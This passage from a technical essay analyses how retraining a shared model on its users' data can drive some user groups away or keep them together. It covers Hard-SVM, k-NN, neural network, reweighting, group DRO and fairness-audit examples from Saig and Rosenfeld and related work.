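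Drory and colleagues connect networks to nearest-neighbour theory more directly. In their experiments, a convolutional network tended to predict the most common label among similar training images, and k-NN formulas roughly predicted how its accuracy fell as noise increased. This makes k-NN a reasonable stand-in for a network, but the effective number of neighbours depends on how the network trains.

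Drory and colleagues used *early stopping*, which ends training based on the model's performance on held-out data, because further training could make the network memorise wrong labels. With 20% of the labels randomly changed, their MNIST network still classified almost 100% of test digits correctly. If a network did this well on Saig and Rosenfeld's groups, accuracy would be close to 84% for both groups at every split, and the shares would have almost no tendency to return to their earlier values after a disturbance.

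Companies also have a commercial reason to stop training early. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) trained a larger network, ResNet-18, for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, after randomly changing between 10% and 60% of the labels. Validation accuracy rose and then fell as training continued, and the fall was sharper with more noise. A company with labels this noisy would get a more accurate model by stopping at the peak. But it would also lose much of the memorisation that stable coexistence depends on here, so even a small disagreement between its user groups could be enough for one to exclude the other.

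## When pooled data helps every group but coexistence is unstable

With 1-NN in the bird app, the even split was stable although each group would have been better off alone. The opposite can also happen, when both groups gain from sharing a model but their shares drift away from the split that benefits them.

Under exact minimisation, pooling data cannot help any group, because the best model for a group on its own is at least as accurate for that group as any shared model. Pooling can help only when minimisation is inexact, most commonly because data is limited.

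### Two groups that fill each other's gaps

Saig and Rosenfeld construct an example with the *hard-margin support vector machine* (Hard-SVM). On separable data, Hard-SVM has zero training error, so it counts as ERM. It places the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. With one feature, the boundary is halfway between the two closest examples of opposite classes.

Suppose a service learns from its users' readings whether water is safe. The true limit is 0, and anything above it is unsafe. Half of each group's readings are safe.

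- Group A's safe readings are all just below the limit, at $-\varepsilon$. Its unsafe readings range evenly from $\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$.
- Group B is the mirror image. Its unsafe readings are all at $\varepsilon$, and its safe readings range evenly from $-1-\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$.

If the service trains on $n$ readings from A alone, it quickly learns that $-\varepsilon$ is safe. But its roughly $n/2$ unsafe readings are scattered over a wide range, and the lowest is typically about $2/n$ above the limit. The boundary is therefore about $1/n$ too high, and the service passes some unsafe water. With B alone, the boundary is too low by the same amount.

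When the groups are the same size, the training data usually include readings from both clusters, at $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The boundary is then at 0, and the model makes no errors on either group. It can make errors only if one of the clusters is missing from the data, which happens with probability at most $2(3/4)^n$ because each reading has a 1/4 chance of coming from a given cluster.

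Saig and Rosenfeld prove that, for $n \ge 21$ and $\varepsilon$ below $1/(2n)$, the average error is at least $1/(8n)$ for one group alone and at most $2(3/4)^n$ at the even split. These bounds are loose because the first underestimates the distance to the lowest unsafe reading and the second assumes that the model gets everything wrong whenever a cluster is missing. The table also gives the average errors for a negligible $\varepsilon$.

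| Training readings | One group alone: bound | One group alone: average | Even split: bound | Even split: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | at least 0.60% | 2.3% | at most 0.48% | 0.13% |
| 50 | at least 0.25% | 0.98% | at most 0.0001% | 0.00003% |

Both cases use the same number of readings, so the benefit comes from the mix of data rather than from extra data. Error falls in proportion to $1/n$ for a single group but exponentially for the even split, so the relative advantage of sharing grows with the amount of data.

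### Why the even split doesn't last

Saig and Rosenfeld state that this coexistence is unstable but don't derive it. It is unstable because a missing cluster harms its own group far more than other groups.

Suppose B's cluster is missing from the training data. The lowest unsafe reading then comes from A's scattered ones, so the boundary moves up and all of B's unsafe readings fall on the wrong side. B loses half its accuracy. A's accuracy drops by only about 3 percentage points when $n = 21$, because few of its unsafe readings lie between the limit and the new boundary.

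If A has share $p$, B's cluster is missing with probability $\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)^n$ and A's with probability $\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)^n$. Ignoring the smaller losses, the difference in fitness is

$$F_A - F_B \approx \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)^n - \left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)^n\right].$$

This is zero at an even split and rises with A's share, so the split is unstable. These are the accuracies for 21 training readings, with the smaller losses included:

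| A's share | Chance that B's cluster is missing | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24% | 99.87% | 99.87% |
| 60% | 0.92% | 99.94% | 99.54% |
| 80% | 10.9% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 97.7% | 50.0% |

A's accuracy first rises slightly as A grows, because its cluster is less likely to be missing. It later falls as the service loses the readings from B that kept the boundary in place. By then B is doing much worse than A, so B continues to shrink. Overall accuracy ends at 97.7%, about two points below where it started. Under exact minimisation, overall accuracy could not have fallen.

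The same thing happens whenever two groups are mirror images of each other. By symmetry, the slope of $F_A - F_B$ at the even split is twice the slope of $F_A$. If this slope is positive, a group gains accuracy by growing slightly beyond half, and the even split is unstable. If sharing also benefits both groups, each group's accuracy must peak when it makes up more than half of the users but not all of them.

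Limited data causes the instability here. A boundary at 0 classifies both groups perfectly, so exact minimisation would leave any split between them unchanged. Saig and Rosenfeld suspect that sampling effects alone will rarely make coexistence stable. This seems reasonable, since extra data from a group usually helps that group most.

But the instability can be extremely slow. If users stay with a probability equal to their group's accuracy, a small gap takes about 90 rounds to double with 21 readings per round, and about 150,000 rounds with 50. A large disturbance is more dangerous. If A reaches 90% of the users, B's cluster is missing from 7.7% of training sets of 50 readings, which lowers B's accuracy by almost 4 points on average.

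### Photos and their mirror images

Saig and Rosenfeld also found that pooled data can help both groups while their coexistence is unstable, this time with a neural network trained on CIFAR-10. Group A had the original photos, and group B had the same photos flipped left to right, which doesn't change what they show. They trained a small ResNet-9 on different mixtures of the two, with 20 repetitions, and measured its accuracy on original and flipped test images.

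With only one group, accuracy on that group was 92.6%. At the even split, accuracy was 93.5% on both groups, so pooling their data removed about one error in eight. But the even split was unstable, and the only stable states had a single group. If the shares drift apart, one group disappears and the other ends up 0.9 points less accurate than at the even split.

The size of the gain is credible because training on an even mixture closely resembles random flipping, a standard technique that mirrors about half of the training images. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, found that random flipping raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.3% to 93.1% with 10 passes through the data, and from 93.0% to 94.0% with 40, using 400 runs per setting.

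But the gain depends on the rest of the training. On the larger ImageNet dataset, Jordan found that flipping improved a network's accuracy by almost 3 points when training used light random cropping, but barely improved it when training used heavy cropping. A company that already varies its images in other ways may gain little from a second group of this kind.

Real groups would also supply different photos, each in one orientation. Saig and Rosenfeld instead set the mixture by changing the probability that the training code flips an image. Training code normally redraws random flips on every pass, so a network is trained on most photos in both orientations. If their code did the same, the experiment may overstate what two real groups would gain from pooling a fixed number of photos.

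Saig and Rosenfeld simulated the shares in this experiment, without real users. In every round, they multiplied each group's size by one plus its accuracy, then rescaled. Small differences in accuracy change the shares slowly under this rule. If accuracy were always one percentage point higher for A, it would need about 490 rounds to grow from 60% to 95% of the users.

### Training on the opposite imbalance

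A company that wants to keep both groups could change how it trains. Saig and Rosenfeld propose that, if the shares are $p$ and the unstable equilibrium is at $p^*$, the company should train as if the shares were

$$2p^* - p.$$

This is $p$ reflected about $p^*$. If the equilibrium is an even split and A has grown to 60%, the company trains as if A had 40%. The model then favours B, so B grows and A's share falls back.

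To return a disturbed split to $p^*$, the company has to overcorrect, so that the group that has grown gets lower accuracy than the other. Training as if the shares were $p^*$ would only equalise accuracy, which leaves the split where it is, as robust training does in a closed population.

For two groups, the reversal follows from the stability test. At an unstable equilibrium, $F_A - F_B$ rises through zero. Training at $2p^* - p$ reflects this curve around $p^*$, so it falls through zero instead.

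Saig and Rosenfeld prove the result for any number of groups under exact minimisation. Recall that $V(p)$, the highest overall accuracy that any model can reach, is convex, and that its gradient is the list of group accuracies. The new training procedure has the potential

$$W(p) = -V(2p^* - p).$$

Differentiating $W$ produces a second minus sign, which cancels the first, so the gradient of $W$ at $p$ is the list of accuracies at $2p^* - p$. These are the fitnesses under the new procedure. All groups have equal accuracy at $p^*$, so $V$ is level there, and because $V$ is convex, this is its minimum. $W$ therefore has its maximum at $p^*$, and the shares climb towards it.

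If $V$ is flat around $p^*$, as it was with the compromise recogniser, there is no drift, so a disturbed split stays at its new value.

The proof also implies that the company would give up accuracy to keep all its groups. Since $p^*$ is the minimum of $V$, the remedy holds the service at the split where the best possible overall accuracy is lowest. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, the remedy instead held the shares at an even split that was better for both groups than being alone. The proof doesn't cover that case, because the network isn't an exact minimiser, but the two-group test does.

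With three or more groups and inexact training, an equilibrium may be stable against some disturbances and unstable against others. The remedy would reverse both, so the equilibrium would become unstable against the disturbances it previously withstood.

### Overshooting

The proof treats change as continuous, but companies retrain in rounds, so the correction can overshoot. In the squared-loss example with needs of $-1$ and $+1$ and retention $e^{-R}$, ordinary retraining triples a small gap between the groups' shares each round. With the remedy, a 60/40 split becomes 40.3/59.7 after one round and 59.5/40.5 after two, so the larger group becomes the smaller one every round and the gap barely shrinks. If users reacted 1.5 times as sharply to loss, the groups would still swap places each round, but a small gap would double each time.

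A weaker correction works better in this example. If the company trains as if the split were 45/55 instead of 40/60, a 60/40 split returns to 50.1/49.9 in one round. But to choose the right strength, the company has to know how sharply its users react.

### Checking the weights

A company can't choose who its users are, but it can give their examples different weights in training. To turn actual shares $p_k$ into training shares $2p^*_k - p_k$, each example from group $k$ needs the weight

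$$w_k = \frac{2p^*_k - p_k}{p_k}.$$

With $p = (0.6, 0.4)$ and $p^* = (0.5, 0.5)$, the training shares should be $(0.4, 0.6)$. Dividing these by the actual shares gives weights of $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$ for A and $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ for B.

Saig and Rosenfeld print the reciprocal, $p_k/(2p^*_k - p_k)$, which would weight A by 1.5 and B by 0.67. The weighted amounts would be 0.9 and 0.27, so A would make up 77% of the training data by weight. This would speed up the drift that the remedy is meant to reverse. The mistake doesn't affect the proof, which uses the training shares directly. The simulation didn't need weights either, because it interpolated between accuracies already measured at different mixtures.

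### When weighting has no effect

Even the correct weights may do little in a large neural network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that weights affect a network early in training, but that the effect fades with further training if the network can separate the classes in its training data. Once the network fits every example, it no longer has to trade errors on one group for errors on another. Adding a penalty on large network parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals. Byrd and Lipton say it is unclear why anyone should have to adjust such a penalty to get the weighting they asked for.

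Later work supports this. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites findings that weighting common loss functions doesn't change the model that training eventually reaches, and that larger networks respond less to weights. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the effect of weighting early in training, which suggests that a company relying on weights should stop training early.

The weights have no effect on Hard-SVM, because its boundary depends only on the positions of the two closest readings of opposite classes. In the water example, a company that used weights would therefore see the same drift as before.

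The alternative is to change which examples the model trains on. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that discarding majority examples can lower a large model's error on the minority when giving the minority more weight does not. The two approaches do about equally well on common benchmarks.

Discarding data has its own drawback. Suppose a company has 600 examples from A and 400 from B. To train on 40% A and 60% B, it can keep all 400 from B but only 267 from A, so it discards a third of its data. In the water example with 21 readings, discarding the same proportion of A's readings would give accuracies of about 97.5% on A and 99.3% on B. A's share would fall, as intended, but until it did, accuracy on A would be slightly lower than if A were alone.

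### What the company needs to know

Unlike distributionally robust training, this remedy needs group labels, because the company has to measure each group's share and treat the groups differently.

The company also has to know $p^*$. In the symmetric examples it is 50/50. In a real service, the shares move away from an unstable equilibrium, so the company can't find $p^*$ by watching them. It could look for $p^*$ by training models on different mixtures and comparing their accuracy on each group.

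If the company's estimate of $p^*$ is slightly wrong, the two groups can still coexist, but at a different split. Suppose the true equilibrium is 50/50 and the company believes it is 55/45. The groups are equally well served only when the company trains at 50/50. This requires $2 \times 0.55 - p = 0.5$, so A's share $p$ settles at 60%. The error in the final split is twice the error in the estimate. If the company estimated A's equilibrium share at 75% or above, no mixed split would give the groups equal accuracy.

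Applying the remedy to an equilibrium that is already stable is a more serious mistake. For the spam filter at $\lambda = 0.05$, ordinary training brings the shares back to 50/50, but training on the opposite imbalance would push them apart.

The remedy is also only local. If $p^*$ gives A 30% of the users and A has grown to 70%, the formula gives A a training share of −10%, which is impossible. Even when the shares are valid, training can depend heavily on very little data. At a 90/10 split with an even target, each example from B has a weight of 9, so a tenth of the examples carry 90% of the weight. If B has already left, there are no new examples from B to weight.

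The remedy is also no longer standard ERM, so coexistence achieved this way doesn't support Saig and Rosenfeld's claim. Only the examples with a surrogate loss and memorised labels can support it.

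## What happens to the worst-served group

The spam filter and the models that memorise wrong labels are the only cases so far in which ordinary training stably keeps two groups together. Saig and Rosenfeld claim that such coexistence is possible "without compromising worst-group accuracy". They don't name the alternative they have in mind, and there are four natural ones:

- Equality: do all the groups still present get the same accuracy?
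- Being alone: does each group do at least as well as it would as the only group?
- Exclusion: does the worst-served group do at least as well as it would if one group had taken over, counting the groups that left?
- The best possible: could another model give the worst-served group higher accuracy?

When fitness is accuracy, groups that coexist always have equal accuracy, so they meet the equality criterion. A state with only one group also meets it, because there is no other group to compare. We therefore cannot use this criterion to tell whether the service has harmed anyone.

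The table applies all four comparisons to the examples. The figures in brackets are the accuracies that coexistence has to match.

| Case | Stable? | Accuracy of both groups (equality) | Against being alone | Against exclusion | Against the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter, $\lambda = 0.05$ | yes | 100% | better (95.8%) | better (95.8%) | equal (100%) |
| Bird app, 1-NN | yes | 73.1% | worse (74.4%) | worse (74.4%) | worse (84%) |
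| Bird app, 3-NN | yes | 79.3% | better (79.0%) | better (79.0%) | worse (84%) |
| Network on MNIST | yes | 80.4% | better | better | worse (84%) |
| Water test, 21 readings | no | 99.87% | better (97.7%) | better (50.0%) | slightly worse (100%) |
| Network on CIFAR-10 | no | 93.5% | better (92.6%) | better (92.6% or less) | unknown |

The spam filter passes every comparison. The bird app with 1-NN fails all of them except equality, because training on only one group would make it more accurate for both.

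The spam filter gets a perfect score partly because one boundary suits both groups. In the modified version, where the groups label a few messages differently, the best single boundary gives each group 99.50%. The two stable mixtures, one on either side of an even split, give both groups 99.47%. A group on its own would get about 96%. So training on a surrogate loss can retain two groups that disagree while barely reducing the worst-served group's accuracy.

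### Where the worst-served group does best

Suppose that a company minimises exactly and that the shares $p^*$ are a coexistence equilibrium with every group present. Let $h^*$ be the model it deploys there and $e^*$ the model's error rate, which is the same for every group. For any other model $h$ with group error rates $R_k(h)$,

$$\max_k R_k(h) \;\ge\; \sum_k p^*_k R_k(h) \;\ge\; \sum_k p^*_k R_k(h^*) = e^*.$$

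The first inequality holds because the highest of several numbers is at least as high as any weighted average of them. The second holds because $h^*$ has the lowest average error at $p^*$. Every model in the class therefore has an error rate of at least $e^*$ on some group, so none has better worst-group accuracy than $h^*$.

Under exact minimisation this equilibrium is never strictly stable, and where $V$ has no flat stretch, the shares drift away from the point that is best for the worst-off group. In the squared-loss example that starts from a 51/49 split, group B's loss more than triples in four rounds, while the average loss of current users falls from 1.00 to 0.18. A company that looked only at that average would see steady improvement.

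The proof works only if some model serves every group equally well at $p^*$, and such a model may not exist. For example, a company might have only the two recognisers from earlier, one 97% accurate on A and 78% on B, the other 82% on A and 94% on B. The company could send a random 39% of requests to the recogniser that favours A and the rest to the other. Both groups would then get 87.8% accuracy, whereas using a single recogniser gives a worst-group accuracy of at most 82%.

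If one group is harder to serve under every model, there may also be no coexistence equilibrium. For example, the callers on noisy streets disappear even though no model could serve them better. High worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee that the worst-served group survives.

A similar bound covers inexact training. Suppose all the groups have the same accuracy at shares $p^*$, and the model's overall accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in its class for that mixture. For any model in the class, the worst group's error rate is at least as high as the model's average error rate on the mixture, and that average can be at most $\varepsilon$ below the common error rate. Worst-group accuracy is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the class.

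This limits how much accuracy the worst-served group can lose through coexistence. With 1-NN, the bird app is 10.9 points below the best overall accuracy, and its worst-group accuracy falls short by the same amount. For the MNIST network the shortfall is 3.6 points. The bound covers only the groups present at $p^*$, not any group that has already left.

### Giving more weight to the groups that do worst

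Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise its loss on the worst-served group. Unlike the 2018 method of Hashimoto and colleagues, it uses group labels. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) describes group DRO as minimising the loss on the worst possible mixture of groups, whereas ERM minimises the loss on the actual mixture.

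A common way to find that mixture is to give each group a weight $q_k$ and repeatedly raise the weights of groups with high losses. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, use an update of this kind, with losses that also allow for errors in each group's data. With ordinary group losses $R_k$ and a step size $\eta$, it is

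$$q_k^{\text{next}} = \frac{q_k\,e^{\eta R_k}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{\eta R_j}}.$$

Compare this with a closed population whose users stay with probability $e^{-R_k}$. Their shares follow

$$p_k^{\text{next}} = \frac{p_k\,e^{-R_k}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{-R_j}}.$$

The two updates differ only in step size and sign. Users leave the groups with high losses, while Group DRO moves training weight towards those groups. If the company fully retrains the squared-loss model after every update, users' departures under ERM triple a small gap in the shares every round, whereas Group DRO with $\eta = 0.1$ shrinks a small gap from equal weights by a fifth at each step.

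In this example, the weights settle at $p^*$ whatever the actual shares are. Group DRO therefore deploys the model that exact minimisation would deploy at the unstable equilibrium. Like the 2018 method, it doesn't bring the shares back to $p^*$.

Group DRO also can't replace missing data. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) distinguishes the weight a planner puts on a group's errors from the amount of information available about that group. Under ERM, a group's share of the data determines both, so both fall as the group shrinks. Group DRO can restore the weight, but if only 15 speakers of accent B remain, the model still has to learn the accent from those 15 people.

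### How much robust training gains on fixed populations

Recent comparisons between ERM and robust training keep the groups' shares in the training data fixed, and nobody leaves. Two common tests use photographs. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear over water, so a model that relies on the background makes mistakes on waterbirds over land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, report these accuracies:

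| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 90.6% | 97.3% | 92.7% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 89.3% | 94.9% | 92.6% |

Group DRO improves accuracy on the worst group by 28 and 42 points and lowers average accuracy by a few points. These figures can't settle the claim about coexistence, because ERM would serve all the groups present equally well if their shares had reached an equilibrium. They do show how much ERM's accuracy can differ between groups at other shares. If the Waterbirds groups were users who stayed with a probability equal to the model's accuracy on their group, the worst-served group would lose about 36% of its share in one round under ERM and about 2% under Group DRO.

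The gain varies a lot with the task and the method. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) reports a test on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, in which distributionally robust training reached 69.9% and ERM 67.1% at the largest shift in the mix of groups. With no shift, robust training was a point worse. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) retrained only the last layer of a network. On Waterbirds, doing this with Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% to 65.4%, while doing it with group-balanced data raised accuracy to 81.2%.

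Large networks in particular can memorise their few minority examples and still rely on the background for new ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that every group then has a low training loss, so focusing on the highest loss can produce much the same biased model as ERM.

Group DRO also assumes that the training examples represent each group well. Jo and colleagues trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%, while their own method, which allows for changes within groups, reached 72.1%. This weakness is serious for a service that loses users, because the members of a group who stay may be the ones the model already serves well, and their data may poorly represent those who left.

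Companies often lack group labels as well. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised average worst-group accuracy on its benchmarks from 83.9% to 87.0%, compared with earlier methods with the same access to labels. The method needs group labels only for a separate validation set, not for the training data. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) objects that researchers often evaluate such methods as if they knew every relevant group in advance. A group that left before anyone collected the validation data would be missing from it.

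How well a service works for a group also depends on more than accuracy. Octadion and colleagues studied models that return a set of possible labels, which should include the right one 90% of the time. One ordinary model's sets included the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land. Setting a separate confidence threshold for each group closed most of this gap for every training method tested, without retraining.

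### Equal accuracy among those who stayed

Saig and Rosenfeld warn that a service may look fair only because it drove some groups away. This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain.

An audit of the recogniser's users would find a 19-point gap between the accents at the start and no gap once the last speaker with accent B had left, even if the model had not changed.

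If accuracy alone determines fitness, no absent group would have higher accuracy than the groups present at an equilibrium in Saig and Rosenfeld's sense. Worst-group accuracy among current users is therefore at least as high as it would be with absent groups included. In the water test, it is almost 48 points higher.

This may not hold if groups differ in patience. An impatient group with good alternatives might leave even though the model is more accurate for it than for the people who stay.

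### What an auditor would have to measure

To tell whether equal accuracy reflects good service or past departures, an auditor would need information about people who no longer use the service or never did:

- the accuracy that each group received before its members left, and how fast they left;
- the current model's accuracy on former and potential users;
- each group's share of current users, compared with its share of the people who could use the service;
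- the accuracy that a different model could reach on the missing groups.

A low share alone is not enough evidence, because people may stay away for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The model's accuracy on them is more informative and, for a speech recogniser, fairly easy to measure. The auditor can record people who don't use the service, run the recogniser on the recordings and compare its output with human transcripts.

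This is much harder in lending, because a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated a lender whose decisions affect who applies next. When they trained the lender to approve creditworthy men and women at equal rates, it met that criterion early on. But between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. Once a group stops applying, it produces no new data. When they instead trained the lender to close the gap in wealth, nearly everyone received loans.

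*P2NIA* (2025) shows that an outside auditor who tests a system on the wrong population gets a biased estimate of its fairness. A sample drawn from complaints could be biased in the opposite direction from a sample of current users, because people whom a system has treated unfairly are more likely to ask for an audit. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (2020) tested this effect on census data in which about 15% of people had received discriminatory decisions. Audits were much less accurate when they used samples with a different percentage.

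The auditor may not know who belongs to which group either. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that run audits have incomplete demographic data, and the gaps are sometimes more common in some groups than others.

*Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate a group's share without learning any individual's membership. Each person is asked whether they belong to the group and flips a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If a fraction $\beta$ of people say yes, the group's share is about $2\beta - 1/2$, so if 35% say yes, the share is about 20%. An auditor could use this to compare a service's users with the wider population, but it wouldn't show how well the model serves either group.

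### Is coexistence worth having?

Saig and Rosenfeld consider coexistence neither good nor bad in itself. A recommendation platform may want to keep a variety of creators and audiences, but when video formats or payment systems compete, people can benefit from settling on one. A group in their model can be a set of people, a strategy or a product standard. Losing a video format is not unfair to anyone in the way that losing the speakers of an accent might be.

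Hashimoto and colleagues treat accuracy as a resource to distribute. They start from the moral philosopher John Rawls's *difference principle*, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off. Rawls also argued that such an arrangement is stable, because minorities consent to it and try to maintain it.

Under exact minimisation, the split that is best for the worst-served group is unstable. Rawls's argument concerns a society that deliberately adopts the principle of favouring its worst-off members, so this result doesn't refute it. Users here only react to how well the model works for them. The closest equivalent to Rawls's society is a company that deliberately trains its model for the worst-served group.

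An old objection to valuing equality for its own sake is *levelling down*. As *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains it, citing Parfit and Crisp, reducing inequality is no improvement if it only makes the better-off worse off. The 1-NN bird app is an example of levelling down if absent users are counted at the accuracy they would get by using it. Under coexistence, accuracy is 73.1% for both groups, instead of 74.4% for coastal users and 80.0% for inland users.

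But inland users who have left don't benefit from that 80.0%. If they have no other way to identify birds, coexistence gives them a useful service and lowers accuracy for coastal users by 1.3 points. Whether this counts as levelling down depends on what alternatives people have to the service.

The difference principle avoids the objection because it favours a change only if the worst-off gain, but such a change can still make everyone else much worse off. In the squared-loss example with 90% of users in A, moving from ERM to the best model for the worst-off lowers B's loss from 3.24 to 1, but raises A's from 0.04 to 1 and the average from 0.36 to 1. Someone who gives every user equal weight would therefore reject a change that someone who gives priority to the worst-off would accept.

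People can also disagree about who is worst off. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) compares methods that minimise the highest group loss with methods that minimise the highest *regret*, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss any model could give it. Suppose noise in B's recordings adds 1 to B's loss in the squared-loss example, whichever model is used. Minimising the highest loss sets $\theta = 0.25$ and gives both groups a loss of 1.56. Minimising the highest regret sets $\theta = 0$ and gives A a loss of 1 and B a loss of 2, so each group has a regret of 1.

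Minimising regret leaves out the loss caused by noise, while minimising the highest loss accepts a higher loss for A to reduce B's. In a closed population where both groups react to loss in the same way, only the model with equal losses would stop B from losing share.

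## How the answer depends on what users do

Theorem 1 assumes that a group keeps gaining share as long as it is better served. Whether real groups do so depends on how people join and leave, what limits a group's growth, and whether users have alternatives.

### Shares and head counts

Exclusion in the theorem concerns a group's share of users in the limit, so an excluded group may still be gaining members.

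Suppose two groups start with 1,000 users each, and one grows by 8% per step and the other by 6%. After 100 steps, the slower group is 339 times its original size, but its share has fallen from 50% to about 13%. Its share drops below 1% after about 246 steps. By then, the slower group would have 1.7 billion users and the faster group would have more than the world's population.

A group's share of users can also rise while its number of users falls. In the squared-loss example that starts from a 51/49 split, group A's share rises to 95% even though A loses 94% of its users.

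Growth has to stop somewhere, and the outcome depends on what stops it. In the recogniser example, suppose that satisfied users invite new ones at a rate equal to the model's accuracy, and that everyone drops out at rate 0.5. With no limit, both accent groups grow forever and B's share tends to zero. Now suppose the service gets crowded, which slows growth for everyone by an amount proportional to the total number of users $N$:

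$$\frac{dN_k}{dt} = N_k\,(F_k - \delta - cN).$$

The crowding term, like the drop-out rate, cancels out of the shares. But B now loses people as well as share. Once A fills the service, crowding offsets A's growth rate of $0.97 - 0.5 = 0.47$. B's accuracy is at most 78%, so B then shrinks at a rate of at least $0.47 - (0.78 - 0.5) = 0.19$.

If each group instead has its own size limit, both can survive. Suppose that 700,000 speakers of A and 300,000 speakers of B could use the recogniser, and that a group's growth slows only as it approaches its own limit. At 97% accuracy for A and 78% for B, both groups recruit faster than they lose members, so both reach their limits and the split settles at 70/30. If some speakers of B leave, others take their place. The split is stable even though the recogniser serves B much worse, and this can happen without any flaw in training.

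*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* simulates a platform with a fixed total of 1,000 users from two groups, so one group can grow only if the other shrinks. Whenever a user leaves, a new one arrives, who belongs to each group with a probability equal to that group's current share. The groups started almost equal in size and settled at an uneven mix. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which the group more interested in the platform's content ends up over-represented.

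This kind of replacement does not protect the smaller group. If group $k$ keeps a fraction $\nu_k$ of its members and the average is $\bar\nu$, its share $p_k$ changes by $p_k(\nu_k - \bar\nu)$ per round, which is the discrete-time replicator equation. A mixture can persist only if the groups have equal retention, for example because everyone who remains is satisfied and nobody leaves. The shares would then stay wherever they stopped, so a mixture that persists would not necessarily recover from a disturbance.

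### A ceiling for each group

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a recommender system with a ceiling for each group. A fraction $m$ of potential users belong to group A, who like popular items, and the rest belong to group B, who like niche items. The groups have arrival rates $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$, each between 0 and 1. At each step, a user from A arrives with probability $m\alpha_A$ and a user from B with probability $(1-m)\alpha_B$.

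The system guesses which kind of item the user wants. A correct guess raises the group's arrival rate slightly and a wrong guess lowers it. If $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the system's accuracies on the two groups, the rates change on average by

$$\frac{d\alpha_A}{dt} = m\,\alpha_A\,(2a_A - 1), \qquad \frac{d\alpha_B}{dt} = (1-m)\,\alpha_B\,(2a_B - 1),$$

and stop at 0 or 1. A group's rate therefore rises whenever the system serves it better than chance, however well it serves the other group. There is no exogenous inflow, and a group whose rate reaches zero can't return.

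The system describes each user by a list of numbers $X$ and predicts A if $\theta^\top X$ is positive. It chooses $\theta$ by minimising squared error with a penalty on large values, and it learns much faster than users change their habits. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the groups' average features. The best $\theta$ is then

$$\theta = M^{-1}\big(m\,\alpha_A\,\mu_A - (1-m)\,\alpha_B\,\mu_B\big),$$

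where the matrix $M$ depends on the spread of the features and on the penalty. Within each group the features follow a bell curve, so the system serves B better than chance exactly when $\theta^\top\mu_B$ is negative. Writing $\langle u, v\rangle$ for $u^\top M^{-1} v$, this means

$$m\,\alpha_A\,\langle\mu_A,\mu_B\rangle < (1-m)\,\alpha_B\,\langle\mu_B,\mu_B\rangle.$$

If $\langle\mu_A,\mu_B\rangle$ is positive, which roughly means that the two groups look alike to the system, solving for $m$ gives the threshold in Theorem 4.2 of the paper:

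$$m^* = \frac{\alpha_B\,\langle\mu_B,\mu_B\rangle}{\alpha_A\,\langle\mu_A,\mu_B\rangle + \alpha_B\,\langle\mu_B,\mu_B\rangle}.$$

When A makes up more than $m^*$ of potential users, B's arrival rate falls. This lowers $\alpha_B$, which tends to lower the threshold further. A second condition in the theorem ensures the threshold doesn't rise again as B leaves.

Two other results give conditions under which both groups stay. If $\langle\mu_A,\mu_B\rangle$ is negative at all arrival rates, the left side of the inequality is negative and the right side is positive, so B's rate always rises, and by the same argument so does A's. Both groups then reach their ceilings, even if one is tiny (Theorem 4.3). If the inner product is positive, both groups can still stay when $m$ lies within a certain interval, subject to further conditions on the features (Theorem 4.4). A leaves if $m$ is below this interval,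 and B leaves if it is above. In simulations, a stronger penalty narrowed the interval.

The two groups can't both disappear. At the best $\theta$, the weighted sum $m\alpha_A\,\theta^\top\mu_A - (1-m)\alpha_B\,\theta^\top\mu_B$ is always positive, so the system serves at least one group better than chance.

### An equally large group can leave

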